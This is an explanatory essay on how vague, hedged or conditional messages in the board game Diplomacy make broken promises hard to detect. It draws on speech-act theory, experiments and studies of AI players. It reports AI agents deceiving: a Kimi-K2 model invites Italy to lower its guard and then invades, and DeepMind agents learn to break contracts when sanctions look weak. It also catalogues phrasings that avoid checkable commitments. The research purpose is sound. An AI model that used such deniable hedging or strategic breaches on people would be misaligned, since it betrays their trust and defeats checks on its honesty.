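# Vague and hedged messages in Diplomacy, and why they make betrayal hard to detect

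## How Diplomacy lets researchers compare words with actions

Diplomacy, designed by Allan B. Calhamer and sold since 1959, is a seven-player board game about making and breaking alliances in Europe before the First World War. The only luck is in the draw for countries at the start. Each turn, players negotiate, mostly in private, and then write orders for all their armies and fleets. Researchers who study deception like the game because they can compare these orders with what the same player told a neighbour a few minutes earlier. Outside a game, hardly anyone keeps a full record of both what a person promised and what the person then did.

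How well researchers can compare a message with a player's orders depends on how specific the message is. They can check a promise to send a particular fleet to a particular province against the order, but "I have no plans against you" is compatible with almost any order. How researchers treat such vague messages affects how much betrayal they find.

### The rules

Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023) gives each player one of seven powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 34 supply centres, provinces that each sustain one army or fleet, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Every power starts with three units except Russia, which has four.

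Players talk before each turn, for 30 minutes before the first and 15 minutes before each later one. They may say anything, and nothing they say or agree to in writing is binding. Players call these messages "press", and a game that allows free natural-language messages "full press". Each player then secretly writes one order for each unit, and everyone reveals their orders together, so the victim of a betrayal learns of it too late to respond that turn.

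A unit can hold (stay put), move to a neighbouring province, or support another unit by adding its strength to that unit's hold or move. Fleets can also convoy armies across water. All units are equally strong, and a province has room for only one. When two units with equal support try to enter the same province, both stay where they were. Most players call this a bounce, though the rulebook term is "standoff". An attack with one support has a strength of two and defeats an unsupported defender.

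A support order must name the exact move it supports. If an army in Bohemia supports Munich's move to Silesia, and the army in Munich goes to Tyrolia instead, the support fails. Allies who want to help each other therefore have to name specific units and provinces in their messages at least some of the time, so a good deal of Diplomacy talk is concrete enough to check.

### The Black Sea in spring 1901

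The examples use one opening position, in which Russia has a fleet in Sevastopol and Turkey has a fleet in Ankara. Both ports border the Black Sea, and either fleet can enter it on the first turn, spring 1901. Leaving supports aside, the Sevastopol fleet can move to Rumania, the Black Sea or Armenia, or it can hold, according to *The Black Sea Theatre* (2018), a hobby blog's study of the position.

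The main reason to enter the Black Sea is the danger of letting the other power get there first. According to *Black Sea Strategy*, an article on the long-running Diplomacy website The Diplomatic Pouch, neither power can normally "stab" the other (attack it after a show of friendship) without controlling that sea. Each has only one fleet on the sea's shores, so whichever power is shut out must build a second before it can force its rival's fleet to leave, which is a large commitment so early in the game.

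Turkey and Russia also have good reasons to stay out of the Black Sea. Hartl, in *Why Turkey Should Let Russia Have the Black Sea in 1901*, argues that Russia is Turkey's best chance of a local ally. Russia can use its fleet elsewhere. The Diplomatic Pouch's *Shortcuts*, a guide to the names of openings, describes the move from Sevastopol to Rumania as part of an attack on Austria, and says it generally means Russia feels sure of Turkish friendship. The Diplomatic Pouch's *Sevastopol* recommends holding the fleet in Sevastopol if Russia and Turkey have agreed to leave the Black Sea empty as a demilitarised zone, but adds that a hold can equally prepare a stab of Turkey the following autumn.

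Neighbours who want peace but do not trust each other can arrange a bounce. For example, Russia and Turkey can both order fleets into the Black Sea. Both fleets then stay in port, and neither player has to trust the other. Hucknall writes in *An Introduction to Turkish Opening Strategy* that this is probably the best option. According to The Diplomatic Pouch, 71.2% of Turkish players in recorded British postal games opened with Ankara to the Black Sea, and Russia blocked them about two-thirds of the time.

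Russia gives the same order, fleet Sevastopol to Black Sea, for an arranged bounce and for an attack. Hartl thinks that fear of letting the other side in explains the move more often than aggression does. Richard Sharp, in The Diplomatic Pouch's *The Game of Diplomacy*, considers the ambiguity an advantage, since Russia may have announced the move beforehand to the country it seems to threaten. A researcher who had only the orders could not tell the two apart and would need the players' messages, which can also be ambiguous. In his chapter on Turkey, Sharp points out that a Turkish player can tell Russia that the Ankara fleet's move is defensive and tell a naive Austria that it is anti-Russian.

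### From message to order in three steps

To measure betrayal, a researcher first extracts a claim from a message, specifying who promises to do what, with which unit, where and when. The researcher then finds the order or orders that the claim concerns and compares them with the claim.

Researchers have used different tools to compare messages with orders. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, studied 24 games between people and Cicero, the Diplomacy AI that Meta presented in 2022. They trained a parser to turn sentences into moves and counted a commitment as broken when the move was missing from the sender's final orders. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, studied games between language models. They used one instance of GPT-4o to identify promises and another to judge from the orders that followed whether the player had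 kept them.

Suppose that Russia writes to Turkey before the first turn: "I will order Sevastopol to Rumania." Researchers can extract the sender, unit and destination from the message, and the turn from its context. They can then compare the message with the one order Russia gave that fleet. Russia kept its word if the order was a move to Rumania and broke it otherwise, whether or not the move succeeded. If Austria ordered its Budapest army to Rumania on the same turn, the two units would bounce and the fleet would stay in Sevastopol, but Russia would still have kept its word.

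Two other messages that Russia might plausibly have sent give much less to work with.

| Order to the Sevastopol fleet | "I will order Sevastopol to Rumania" | "I have no plans against you" | "Probably bouncing in the Black Sea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to Rumania | Kept | No conflict | Unclear |
| Hold | Broken | No conflict | Unclear |
| Move to the Black Sea | Broken | Unclear: attack or precaution | Match |
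| Move to Armenia | Broken | Unclear, though it looks hostile | Unclear |

"I have no plans against you" names no unit, province or turn, so the first step produces nothing for the second to look up. A generous reader could take the message as a promise to avoid hostile orders. Someone must then decide which orders are hostile, and experienced players disagree about this for the Black Sea. Russia could enter the sea and plausibly explain that it feared Turkey would. The message also describes Russia's state of mind only at the time of writing, so it doesn't rule out a plan that Russia forms ten minutes later.

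"Probably bouncing in the Black Sea" comes closer to naming an order. It names the province, and the unit must be the fleet in Sevastopol, because armies cannot enter water and Russia has no other fleet within reach. If Russia orders that fleet to the Black Sea, the order matches the message. If the fleet holds, the message is hard to score. Calling it a broken promise ignores the word "probably", but calling it kept means accepting a promise that no order could break. It is also unclear whether Russia was promising its own move, proposing that both fleets move, or guessing what would happen. Even a matching order doesn't show that Russia intended a bounce, because a bounce requires Turkey to move too. If Turkey keeps its fleet at home, the same order takes Russia into the Black Sea.

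### Lies, broken commitments and deception

Comparing messages with orders can show that a player broke a commitment, but not that the player lied. A sender breaks a commitment if their final orders don't honour it, whatever they intended. A lie is a message that the sender believes is false when sending it but wants the recipient to believe. Deception is broader than lying because it includes any deliberate attempt to give another player a false belief, even without a false statement.

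A player can break a promise without having lied, for example by honestly changing their mind. Russia might promise to go to Rumania and mean it, then hear a rumour from Austria that Turkey is about to enter the Black Sea. With a minute left, Russia sends its fleet there to block instead. A language model can also break a promise because it took poor notes. Duffy and colleagues have each model summarise the negotiations and warn it that it will not see the full log when it writes its orders.

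A promise that was false from the start looks the same in the orders as one that was sincere but later broken. For example, Russia might tell Turkey that it will move to Rumania when it has already decided on the Black Sea, hoping that Turkey will leave the way open. This is a lie when Russia sends it and a broken commitment once the players reveal their orders. Renegade Game Studios uses a case of this kind to teach the movement rules. Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia but orders it to hold, so two German units that were counting on the space cannot move. A lie can also end in a kept commitment, if Russia lies about going to Rumania but then changes its mind and goes there after all.

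The third case involves no false statement. Russia tells Turkey, truthfully, that its Moscow army is going north to St. Petersburg. Turkey concludes, as Russia hoped, that Russia has no designs on the south. It keeps its fleet out of the Black Sea, and Russia's Sevastopol fleet moves in. Russia's orders are consistent with its messages, so the three-step comparison detects no deception. Wongkamjan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that some top players deceive on purpose without saying anything untrue.

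Elsewhere, the same researchers give an example in which Germany agrees to move to Sweden but instead goes to Denmark to defend itself against France, without telling England. They accept that Germany may not have intended to deceive, but they still call this deception because England continues to believe in the old plan and may act on it. That definition is reasonable for studying the effect on the listener, but it is too broad for judging the speaker's honesty. Germany broke a commitment, but it deceived England only if it kept quiet on purpose.

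In their games, the human players labelled 273 of their own messages to Cicero as lies, while the parser found 63 broken commitments among the messages people sent it. In messages between humans, players labelled 45 lies and the parser found 35 broken commitments. Part of the gap comes from how the two measures work. The parser can read only concrete moves, and in an accuracy check only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real. The players could mark anything that felt deceptive to them, including hedging about the state of an alliance. Still, a study that reported only one of these counts would give a poor idea of the other.

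### Why language-model players revived the question

To tell an honest change of mind from a planned false promise, researchers need a record of what the player intended when writing the message, and people seldom leave one. Wongkamjan and colleagues had to ask their human players to enter their planned moves before each round of talks and to label every message they sent or received. They paid each player at least $70 for a game of about three hours.

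Games between language models automatically produce most of this record. The media company Every launched *AI Diplomacy* in June 2025 with 18 models to see whether systems designed as faithful assistants would keep their word in competition. Duffy and colleagues describe a set-up that saves the messages and orders and gives each model a private diary. After the negotiations, they instruct the model to note which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out. A full game with a small model costs about a dollar, and researchers can replay a single turn dozens of times to see whether a betrayal recurs.

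However, a message can be vague even when the log is complete. In one of the logged games, the model Kimi-K2, playing France, told Italy in autumn 1906 to pull back two armies. In return, it offered to make peace, send a French army to Tuscany and "discuss a DMZ in the Alps". Italy complied. In spring 1908 France invaded. In its diary, it described the army in Tuscany as well placed to threaten Italy and proposed sending it on to Rome. The entry leaves little doubt that the attack was deliberate. It is harder to tell whether France was already lying in 1906, because the entry is about the invasion and not the offer. The offer also set no end date for the peace, so an attack eighteen months later did not clearly break it.

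## Ways a message can avoid a checkable promise

A message is checkable to the extent that it rules out orders its sender could legally give. If the message is consistent with every legal order, comparing it with the orders the sender actually gives can never reveal a broken promise.

### Counting the orders a message rules out

Leaving supports aside, Russia's fleet in Sevastopol has four legal orders in spring 1901: hold, or move to Armenia, the Black Sea or Rumania. "I will move to Rumania" rules out three of the four, so its checkability is 3/4. "I won't enter the Black Sea" rules out one, which gives 1/4. "Probably Rumania" rules out none, because any of the four orders would be consistent with it.

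The fraction measures how easily a researcher could catch Russia breaking its word, not how much the message is worth to Turkey. "I won't enter the Black Sea" and "I won't go to Rumania" both score 1/4, but the first rules out the order Turkey has most reason to fear, while the second would matter little to Turkey. The fraction also affects how dishonest a player looks. A player who ignored their own promises and chose among the four orders at random would break "I will move to Rumania" three times in four, but "I won't enter the Black Sea" only once in four.

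A checkable promise can still mislead. Russia might keep a promise to stay out of the Black Sea but move to Armenia instead, which borders Ankara. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, use the term "pragmatic distortion" for statements that are technically true but misleading. This includes promises that the speaker can keep but that imply something more. They surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception by language models. All 50 tested for false statements, but only three touched on pragmatic distortion.

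### Promises, predictions and intentions

A message can rule out orders without being a promise. According to the philosopher John Searle's *What is a Speech Act?* (1965), someone making a promise must be talking about their own future action and must intend their words to oblige them to do it. Refraining counts as an action, so Russia can promise to stay out of the Black Sea, but it can't promise that Turkey will stay out.

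For a checkable statement to be a promise, the listener must also want what it describes. Russia might send "I will order Sevastopol to Rumania" to both Turkey and Austria, and both could check it equally well. To Turkey it is a reassuring promise, but to Austria, which may want Rumania for itself, it is closer to a warning.

Searle counts an insincere promise as a promise, because the speaker takes responsibility for intending to keep it. Russia therefore can't excuse itself by saying that it never meant to go to Rumania. It has a better excuse if it can show that it never meant to bind itself, because by Searle's account it then made no promise. Most of the defences below are versions of this excuse.

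In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle uses the term "commissives" for promises and other acts that commit the speaker, in varying degrees, to a future course of action. He puts predictions and reports in a different class because they commit the speaker only to something being true. He illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. If the detective writes "bacon" when the man took pork chops, the detective can correct his list. If the shopper's list says "bacon" and he comes home with pork chops, he can't fix the mistake by changing the list, because the mistake was in what he did. Similarly, if Russia promises to go to Rumania and goes elsewhere, its action is at fault, but if it only predicted the move, it made a bad forecast.

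The wording often doesn't settle which of these the speaker meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a forecast or an order. "I'll be in Rumania" is ambiguous in a similar way. Searle's conditions give limited help because he restricts his analysis to full, explicit promises and sets aside the hints and elliptical phrases that Diplomacy players often use.

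### What the recipient infers

Another philosopher, Paul Grice, supplied the standard theory of what speakers communicate without saying it, notably in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He assumed that people in a conversation are cooperating, and so try to be truthful, relevant and as informative as the occasion requires. Listeners use this assumption to work out what a speaker means. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies, "I have to work." Alan will understand that she isn't going, though she hasn't said so. Grice called such an implied meaning an "implicature".

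According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves, for example by adding "I do not mean to imply". Barb could have said, "I have to work, but I'll come afterwards." A Diplomacy player who has just attacked a neighbour can try to cancel an implicature too late, by insisting that the neighbour read too much into a message.

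Whether that excuse works depends on whether people hold speakers to what they implied. Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *Commitment and communication*, tested this with short stories in which one person lets another down. In one story, Thomas invites James to a lunch and tells him that everybody brings food. James answers, "Sure, I'll be there!" and brings nothing. In a second version, he also says that he will bring some food. In a third, he says this even though there will be enough for everyone without it.

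In that study, 294 participants rated how far they would rely on the speaker in future and whether the speaker had broken a promise. They were about as unwilling to rely on someone who had only implied the promise as on someone who had made it explicitly. They were much more forgiving when nobody had needed the promise kept. They were somewhat more willing, though, to say that a speaker had broken an explicit promise than an implied one. A later story about fetching umbrellas showed the same pattern, but one about watching a laptop showed no clear difference between the versions.

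These findings suggest that an annotator's judgment depends on the question asked. For example, annotators may be more lenient when asked "Did Russia break a promise?" than when asked "Would you trust Russia again?" The results may not fully apply to Diplomacy, because the stories were about friends and colleagues with no obvious reason to deceive each other. A Turkish player, however, knows that Russia may profit from misleading them and that the rules make no agreement binding.

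### Seven forms and their defences

In the table, Russia is writing to Turkey before the first turn. In the last two rows, Turkey has just written, "I'd like us both to stay out of the Black Sea."

| Form | Russia's message | Literal meaning | What Turkey will probably infer | Fleet orders that contradict it | Russia's defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail (here, time) | "I'll stay out of the Black Sea" | Russia won't enter for some unstated period | Russia will stay out all year | Black Sea this spring; unclear afterwards | "I only meant this spring" |
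| Probability hedge | "Probably Rumania" | Rumania is more likely than not | The fleet is going to Rumania | None | "I said probably" |
| Report of intention | "I have no plans against you" | Russia has no hostile plan now | Russia won't attack | None | "I changed my mind" |
| Conditional | "I'll go to Rumania if Austria seems friendly" | Russia will go if it judges Austria friendly | Russia will go unless something goes wrong | Any other order, but only if the condition holds | "Austria didn't seem friendly" |
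| Relationship talk | "Happy to work with you" | Russia is willing to cooperate | The two are allies | None | "I was willing, but it didn't work out" |
| Short assent | "Sure" | Russia agrees with something | Both fleets will stay out | Black Sea, if "sure" accepted the proposal | "I meant that I understood" |
| Silence or a change of subject | No answer, or a remark about Austria | Nothing about the Black Sea | Russia has no objection | None | "I never agreed to that" |

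**Missing details.** Russia might say, "I'm sending an army to Ukraine," without saying which one. Its armies in Moscow and Warsaw can both get there, so the message doesn't rule out any order for either army on its own. It rules out only the combinations in which neither army goes. Often the missing detail is clear from the board. For example, the only Russian unit that can move to the Black Sea in spring 1901 is the Sevastopol fleet. Players rely on this, and many of their messages leave out details.

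When a message doesn't name a place, the place can be harder to infer. In one of the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues studied, France and Germany discussed "DMZing our border". The researchers took this to include the Ruhr, a province on the German side, and classed Germany as deceptive for moving there. Germany could reply that the Ruhr was its own territory and that the border was further west.

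**Probability hedges.** According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, a speaker may have to choose between saying less than the listener wants and saying more than the evidence supports. A weather forecaster in that position can reasonably say "probably". The word is odder when Russia tells Turkey where its own fleet will probably go, because Russia decides that. Turkey can infer that Russia is undecided, that Russia's decision depends on someone else, or that Russia would rather not say. A researcher with many such messages could check how often the probable moves happened, but no single order can prove "probably" wrong.

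In Russia's message "Probably bouncing in the Black Sea", "bouncing" makes the message as hard to check as "probably" does. A bounce takes moves by two powers, and on Searle's account Russia can promise only its own. How much "probably" matters depends on whether Russia meant the message as a promise, a forecast or a proposal.

If the message is a promise, removing "probably" would make it rule out the other three orders. If it is a forecast, Russia could still say that it had guessed wrong, even without the word. If it is a proposal, Russia is not committed to anything until Turkey accepts. Russia has also left out the subject of the sentence, so the grammar doesn't show which of these it meant. "I'll move to the Black Sea; please do the same" would separate the promise from the request, and a researcher could then check Russia's promise whatever Turkey did.

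Some messages sound hedged but still make a checkable promise. In the same study, a player controlling Germany wrote, "I am going to try to move to English Channel." Every move in Diplomacy is an attempt, because another unit may block it. If Germany never orders the move, it hasn't tried, so the message is as checkable as "I will order the move".

**Reports of intention.** "I have no plans against you" is weaker than a promise of peace because it describes only the sender's current plans. If the sender decides on Tuesday to attack, that doesn't make a message sent on Monday false.

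Searle removes "intend" from the philosopher J. L. Austin's list of commissive verbs. Unlike "I promise," which can make a promise, "I intend" only expresses an intention. Russia's message is weaker still, because having no plan to attack doesn't mean intending not to. A player who hasn't thought about Turkey at all could send it in good faith.

The word "plans" can also be read narrowly or broadly. Suppose Russia intends to watch Turkey and attack if the Ankara fleet goes elsewhere. Russia may regard this as keeping its options open, but Turkey would certainly call it a plan.

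"Against" has no agreed meaning either, and players could dispute more than moves into the Black Sea. Russia could harm Turkey without attacking it, for example by supporting an Austrian army into Bulgaria later in the year, and say it was only helping Austria. Turkey would probably count that as hostile.

Turkey still has good reason to treat Russia's remark about its current plans as a promise. Turkey wants to know what Russia will do, and the remark would be of little use unless it bore on that. On Grice's assumption that speakers try to be relevant, Turkey will infer that Russia doesn't intend to attack, at least this turn. Turkey would have to infer less from a promise such as "I won't order any unit into the Black Sea or Armenia in 1901", which rules out two of the fleet's four orders for a stated period.

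**Conditionals.** A conditional promise can still be checked if everyone can see whether the condition holds. In one exchange, Turkey proposed a retreat from Serbia to Budapest and Italy replied, "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged." A unit is dislodged when a stronger attack forces it out of its province, and the results of the turn show whether this has happened. Italy owes nothing unless the unit is dislodged, in which case retreating anywhere other than Budapest breaks the promise.

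A conditional promise is harder to check when the sender controls the condition or decides whether it has been met. Another Italian player told Turkey that it was open to an alliance "as long as you don't build too many fleets". Italy can decide later how many is too many. Russia could also promise to move to Rumania "if I can spare the fleet". That promise rules out almost nothing, because Russia can use the fleet elsewhere and then say it couldn't be spared.

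**Relationship talk.** The Italian player who mentioned a worry about fleets also said, "I'm open to working with you against austria!" Wongkamjan and colleagues give this as an example of deception that their method can't detect, since it compares messages only with moves. They report that human players often lie about relationships. But Italy said only that it was willing to cooperate, without saying how or when. A sudden attack on Turkey would make that willingness look false, but Italy could say it had been sincere until Turkey did something to change its mind. An alliance also leaves room for many orders that don't help the ally, so even a long run of selfish moves might not contradict the message.

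**Short assent.** The meaning of a word like "sure" depends on the message before it. Wongkamjan and colleagues treat agreeing to a proposal as committing to the proposed action, which is sensible when the proposal is clear. Germany asked France, "can we keep Burgundy clear?" France answered, "Yes, we can do that", then moved into Burgundy. France could argue that it had only said keeping Burgundy clear was possible, but few people would accept this, because Germany was plainly making a request.

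A reply like "Sure" is ambiguous when there is no proposal to accept. England gave that answer when Germany announced its attempt to take the English Channel. England may have meant that it believed Germany, that it didn't mind, or that it wouldn't get in the way. Only the last meaning restricts England's own orders. A moment later England wrote, "Yeah I am holding London", which is a definite statement about a unit, and then moved its London army to Edinburgh. A researcher can score that statement as a broken commitment but has to guess what "Sure" meant.

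**Silence and changes of subject.** Silence can create an expectation without asserting anything. Bonalumi, Michael and Heintz (2021), in *Perceiving commitments*, asked 364 people to judge a story about two friends who disagree about when to leave for the seaside. Ashley wants to collect Beth at 7 a.m., but Beth prefers 9 a.m. Beth later gives in and messages Ashley that she will be ready at seven. Ashley oversleeps on purpose and arrives at nine.

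The researchers varied what happened to the message. Participants judged Ashley much more harshly if she had read it than if it had never reached her. Among those told she had read it, judgments did not differ significantly between the version in which she replied that she would come at seven and the version in which she said nothing. Her silence mattered partly because Beth was accepting a time that Ashley had proposed. If a demilitarised zone was entirely Turkey's idea and Russia doesn't reply to the proposal, Turkey has a much weaker case for treating the silence as consent.

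A change of subject can suggest an answer more strongly than silence does. Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues recall the perjury case *Bronston v. United States* (1973). A lawyer asked Bronston whether he had ever had a personal bank account in Switzerland. He replied that his company had had one for about six months, which was true but falsely implied that he had never had one himself. A jury convicted him of perjury, but the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction because his answer was literally true. If Turkey asks whether the Sevastopol fleet is going to the Black Sea and Russia replies, "Austria is the one I'm worried about," Turkey may well infer that the fleet is going west, even though Russia hasn't ruled out any of its four possible orders.

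## Why both honest and dishonest players hedge

A player controlling Russia who plans to attack Turkey has good reason to write "I have no plans against you" instead of promising peace, and so does one who hasn't decided what to do. The message works for the attacker partly because undecided players send it too. If only attackers sent it, Turkey would read it as a warning.

### What an attacker gains

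The most obvious benefit of hedging for an attacker is that nobody can prove a broken promise. According to *Communication and deniability*, a study of how people react to denials, a speaker in this position tries not to produce evidence that would support an accusation of lying. The listener can still dispute what the speaker intended, but may avoid the argument because speakers can always claim to know their own past intentions best. If Russia's fleet enters the Black Sea, Turkey can complain about the move but can only guess what Russia was planning when it wrote.

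Vagueness may also reduce retaliation, though probably not by much. Turkey has lost the sea regardless of what Russia wrote, and participants in Bonalumi and colleagues' study were hardly more willing to rely on someone who had broken an implied promise than on someone who had broken an explicit one. Vagueness helps Russia more later, if it wants Turkey's help against someone else and needs an excuse Turkey can accept.

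The third gain is a better reputation with the other five players, who weren't part of the conversation and may judge Russia by what it wrote. In a 1982 magazine article, *The Art of Negotiation in Diplomacy*, Pulsipher argues that novices overrate lying because they think about one game at a time. People who play together repeatedly learn to treat liars as enemies. He thinks an expert lies rarely, only for a very large gain, and otherwise says nothing, changes the subject or talks about trivial things. There is "no altruism involved", he writes, because the expert wants a reputation for reliability to make other players more willing to cooperate.

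This is one experienced player's advice, and he says that other experts would disagree with some of it. He says an expert can also protect their reputation without being vague, by agreeing to an alliance until a stated year or until a particular country is eliminated. Once that point has passed, they can attack without breaking the agreement. He doesn't think vagueness always suits a deceiver, either. He tells players to give plausible, detailed reasons even for agreements they intend to break, because a player who seems uninterested in their own proposal won't be believed.

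### Honest reasons to hedge

Many players hedge because they haven't chosen their orders yet. Russia may talk to Turkey first and to Austria ten minutes later, and what Austria says may change where the fleet in Sevastopol should go. If Russia tells Turkey that the fleet will "probably" go to Rumania, the hedge is accurate, because a definite statement would be overconfident before Russia has decided. Pulsipher notes that some players prefer to stay noncommittal for the first season or even the first year while they get a feel for the game.

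Players also hedge when a decision depends on someone else's reply. Suppose Russia has asked Austria to keep its armies out of Galicia, the province between them, and will send its fleet to Rumania only if Austria agrees. Explaining this to Turkey would reveal that Russia is negotiating with Austria. Russia can instead tell Turkey that the fleet will "probably" move to Rumania, which is truthful about its uncertainty without giving the reason.

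A player may also worry that the recipient will pass the message on. Pulsipher advises players to talk to everyone, including their enemies, and to trade information with anyone who has no immediate stake in their next move. He warns them not to share what they learn too freely, because it may get back to its source. Anyone writing to a player who follows this advice should expect some of what they write to leak. If Russia tells Turkey that it will move its fleet to Rumania, Turkey could show the message to Austria, which could then block the fleet.

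Early in a game, players often don't know what their neighbours want. *The alignment model of indirect communication* (Achimova, Franke and Butz, 2025) models how people speak when they are unsure of a listener's opinion. In one example, a speaker who is delighted by an election result calls it "interesting" instead of "amazing", which is easier to back away from if the listener turns out to be upset. Russia might similarly tell Turkey that Austria "could become a problem". If Turkey agrees, the two can start planning an attack. If Turkey is already friendly with Austria, Russia has no proposal to take back.

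Finally, players leave out what both sides can already see on the map. "Black Sea bounce?" is clear to Turkey in spring 1901, even if a researcher reading only the text would call it underspecified.

### When vagueness is expensive

An honest player can't always afford to be vague, because an ally can't support a move without knowing exactly what it is.

Suppose that in autumn 1901 Austria orders its army in Budapest to Rumania, which is empty, with support from its army in Serbia, so the move has a strength of two. Russia also wants Rumania and has a fleet in Sevastopol and an army in Ukraine. If one moves to Rumania and the other supports it, Russia's move also has a strength of two, and neither country gets in. Russia would take Rumania if Turkey's army in Bulgaria supported its move as well.

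If Russia writes only "Let's take Rumania from Austria", Turkey has to guess which Russian unit will move. If Turkey supports the fleet but Russia sends the army, Turkey's support fails, the attacks are equal and nobody enters Rumania. "Please support my fleet from Sevastopol to Rumania" tells Turkey which unit to support. It also gives a researcher a definite claim to check, and a second one if Turkey agrees.

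Pulsipher similarly says that proposing an attack with "Let's you and me get him" invites the other player to treat you as inferior. A serious proposal explains why the attack helps both countries, how it will work, what the other powers will probably do, how the two allies will divide the gains, and how they can avoid fighting each other afterwards.

Suppose it is spring 1901, and Turkey wants to move its army from Constantinople to Bulgaria and its fleet from Ankara to Constantinople. Russia tells Turkey, "You don't need to worry about me." Neither Turkish order depends on where Russia's fleet goes, as long as it doesn't attack. If Russia honestly intends to move the fleet to Rumania, both players can carry out their plans even though Russia named no unit or province. The vagueness hurts Russia only if Turkey doubts the message and sends the Ankara fleet to the Black Sea as a precaution.

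An arranged bounce is an exception, because it keeps the peace only if both players coordinate. If Russia writes "Probably bouncing in the Black Sea", Turkey may find the message too uncertain, leave its fleet at home and let Russia into the sea, which neither player wanted. An honest Russia therefore has good reason to drop the "probably".

These drawbacks should make players more exact when planning joint attacks than when promising peace, even if they are equally honest in both. The same drawbacks affect deceivers. To lure an ally into a doomed joint attack, a player usually has to promise a specific order, which a researcher can check, but friendly generalities are often enough to persuade a neighbour to leave a border undefended.

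### Agents that negotiate by contract

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind studied Diplomacy negotiation without vague language in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022). They let game-playing agents agree on formal contracts, which list the orders each of two agents may give on the next turn. Any other order breaks the contract, so the agents never have to interpret the contract.

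The researchers tested two negotiation protocols. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, two agents could agree only to a standard Peace contract, which took effect if both proposed it. It barred each agent from moving into a province the other occupied, from entering or holding a supply centre the other owned, and from helping anyone else do so. Under the Propose-Choose protocol, agents proposed contracts that fixed every order both sides would give. Each agent then chose one contract it had made or received, and the contract took effect if both sides chose it. Under both protocols, the agents simulated what might happen next to find deals that would benefit both sides.

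When contracts were binding, agents that negotiated under Propose-Choose won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't negotiate, while those using Mutual Proposal won up to 56% more often. The larger advantage under Propose-Choose fits the idea that exact plans are valuable, but the protocols differed in other ways, and the researchers note that a different standard contract might have done better than Peace.

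They then allowed some agents to break their contracts and gave others ways to respond.

| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Keeps its contracts and goes on trusting agents that break theirs |
| Simple Deviator | Agrees to contracts, then chooses its orders as if they didn't exist |
| Conditional Deviator | Looks for its best orders on the assumption that its partner will keep the contract |
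| Binary Negotiator | Keeps its contracts but makes no more deals with an agent that has broken one with it |
| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps its contracts but works against an agent that has broken one with it |
| Learned Deviator | Keeps its contracts until breaking one looks profitable and safe, then acts as a Conditional Deviator |

Conditional Deviators won two or three times as often as Baseline Negotiators. Binary Negotiators greatly reduced that advantage, and Sanctioning Agents reduced it further. After a breach, a Sanctioning Agent chose orders to maximize its own estimated chance of winning minus the offender's, so it would accept a lower chance of winning to lower the offender's. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, they won more often than the deviators.

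A Learned Deviator was tuned against six Sanctioning Agents to test whether a cleverer deviator could get round the sanctions. It learned to wait to break a contract until it had a lot to gain and the others had little power to retaliate. Under Mutual Proposal, it kept 99.8% of its contracts and won only 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents. Under Propose-Choose, it kept 99.7% and won only 1.0% more often. Its first breach under Mutual Proposal came on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. In the few games where it broke a contract, it won about 53% of the time.

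*AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) reports that sanctions help keep agents honest. That is fair for agents that can communicate only through contracts, but the result may not carry over to free language. The Learned Deviator could only choose when to break an agreement, whereas a player writing ordinary messages can also escape punishment by never making a clear promise. If players are punished only for provable breaches, they will probably learn to make fewer provable promises as well as to keep the ones they make, though Kramár and colleagues didn't test this. The need for coordination should limit the effect, because a player who never commits to anything can't take part in many joint attacks.

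Making every promise formal would solve only part of the problem. Even if Russia and Turkey signed the Peace contract in spring 1901, Russia could still give its Sevastopol fleet any of the four possible orders. Neither the Black Sea nor Armenia is a supply centre, and Turkey has no unit in either, so moving there wouldn't break the contract. The contract's terms are clear, but they don't forbid the move Turkey has most reason to fear.

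Formal systems can specify how long an agreement lasts. *Agent Madoff* (Tan, 2019) describes a competition for Diplomacy programs in which agents could agree to demilitarise particular provinces. Each deal had to list the year, season, powers and provinces, so a program couldn't agree to "stay out of the Black Sea" and later dispute how long the promise lasted. The software also enforced every agreement, so programs couldn't break them.

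### Why conflicting interests make messages coarser

Economists have shown that a speaker may have to be vague even when nobody punishes lies. In the standard model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through a simple version, which can be adapted to Diplomacy.

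Suppose Russia knows how great a danger Austria poses to Turkey, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Turkey considers every value equally likely. Turkey must decide how much of its strength to send west, on the same scale. Turkey wants its response to match the danger. Russia wants the response to be 0.1 higher than the danger, because Turkish units facing Austria can't face Russia. Each player is worse off the further the response is from what they want, and both know about the 0.1 difference.

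Russia can't credibly report the exact danger. If Turkey believed exact reports, Russia would report a danger of 0.3 as 0.4 to get the response it wanted. Turkey knows this, so it wouldn't believe the figure.

Russia may still be able to say truthfully whether the danger is "low" or "high". Call the dividing line c. If Turkey hears "low", its best response is the middle of the lower range, c/2. If it hears "high", its best response is the middle of the upper range, (1 + c)/2. When the danger is exactly c, Russia must have no preference between the two messages, or it would lie about dangers close to the line. Russia's preferred response, c + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between Turkey's two responses:

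c + 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 1/4

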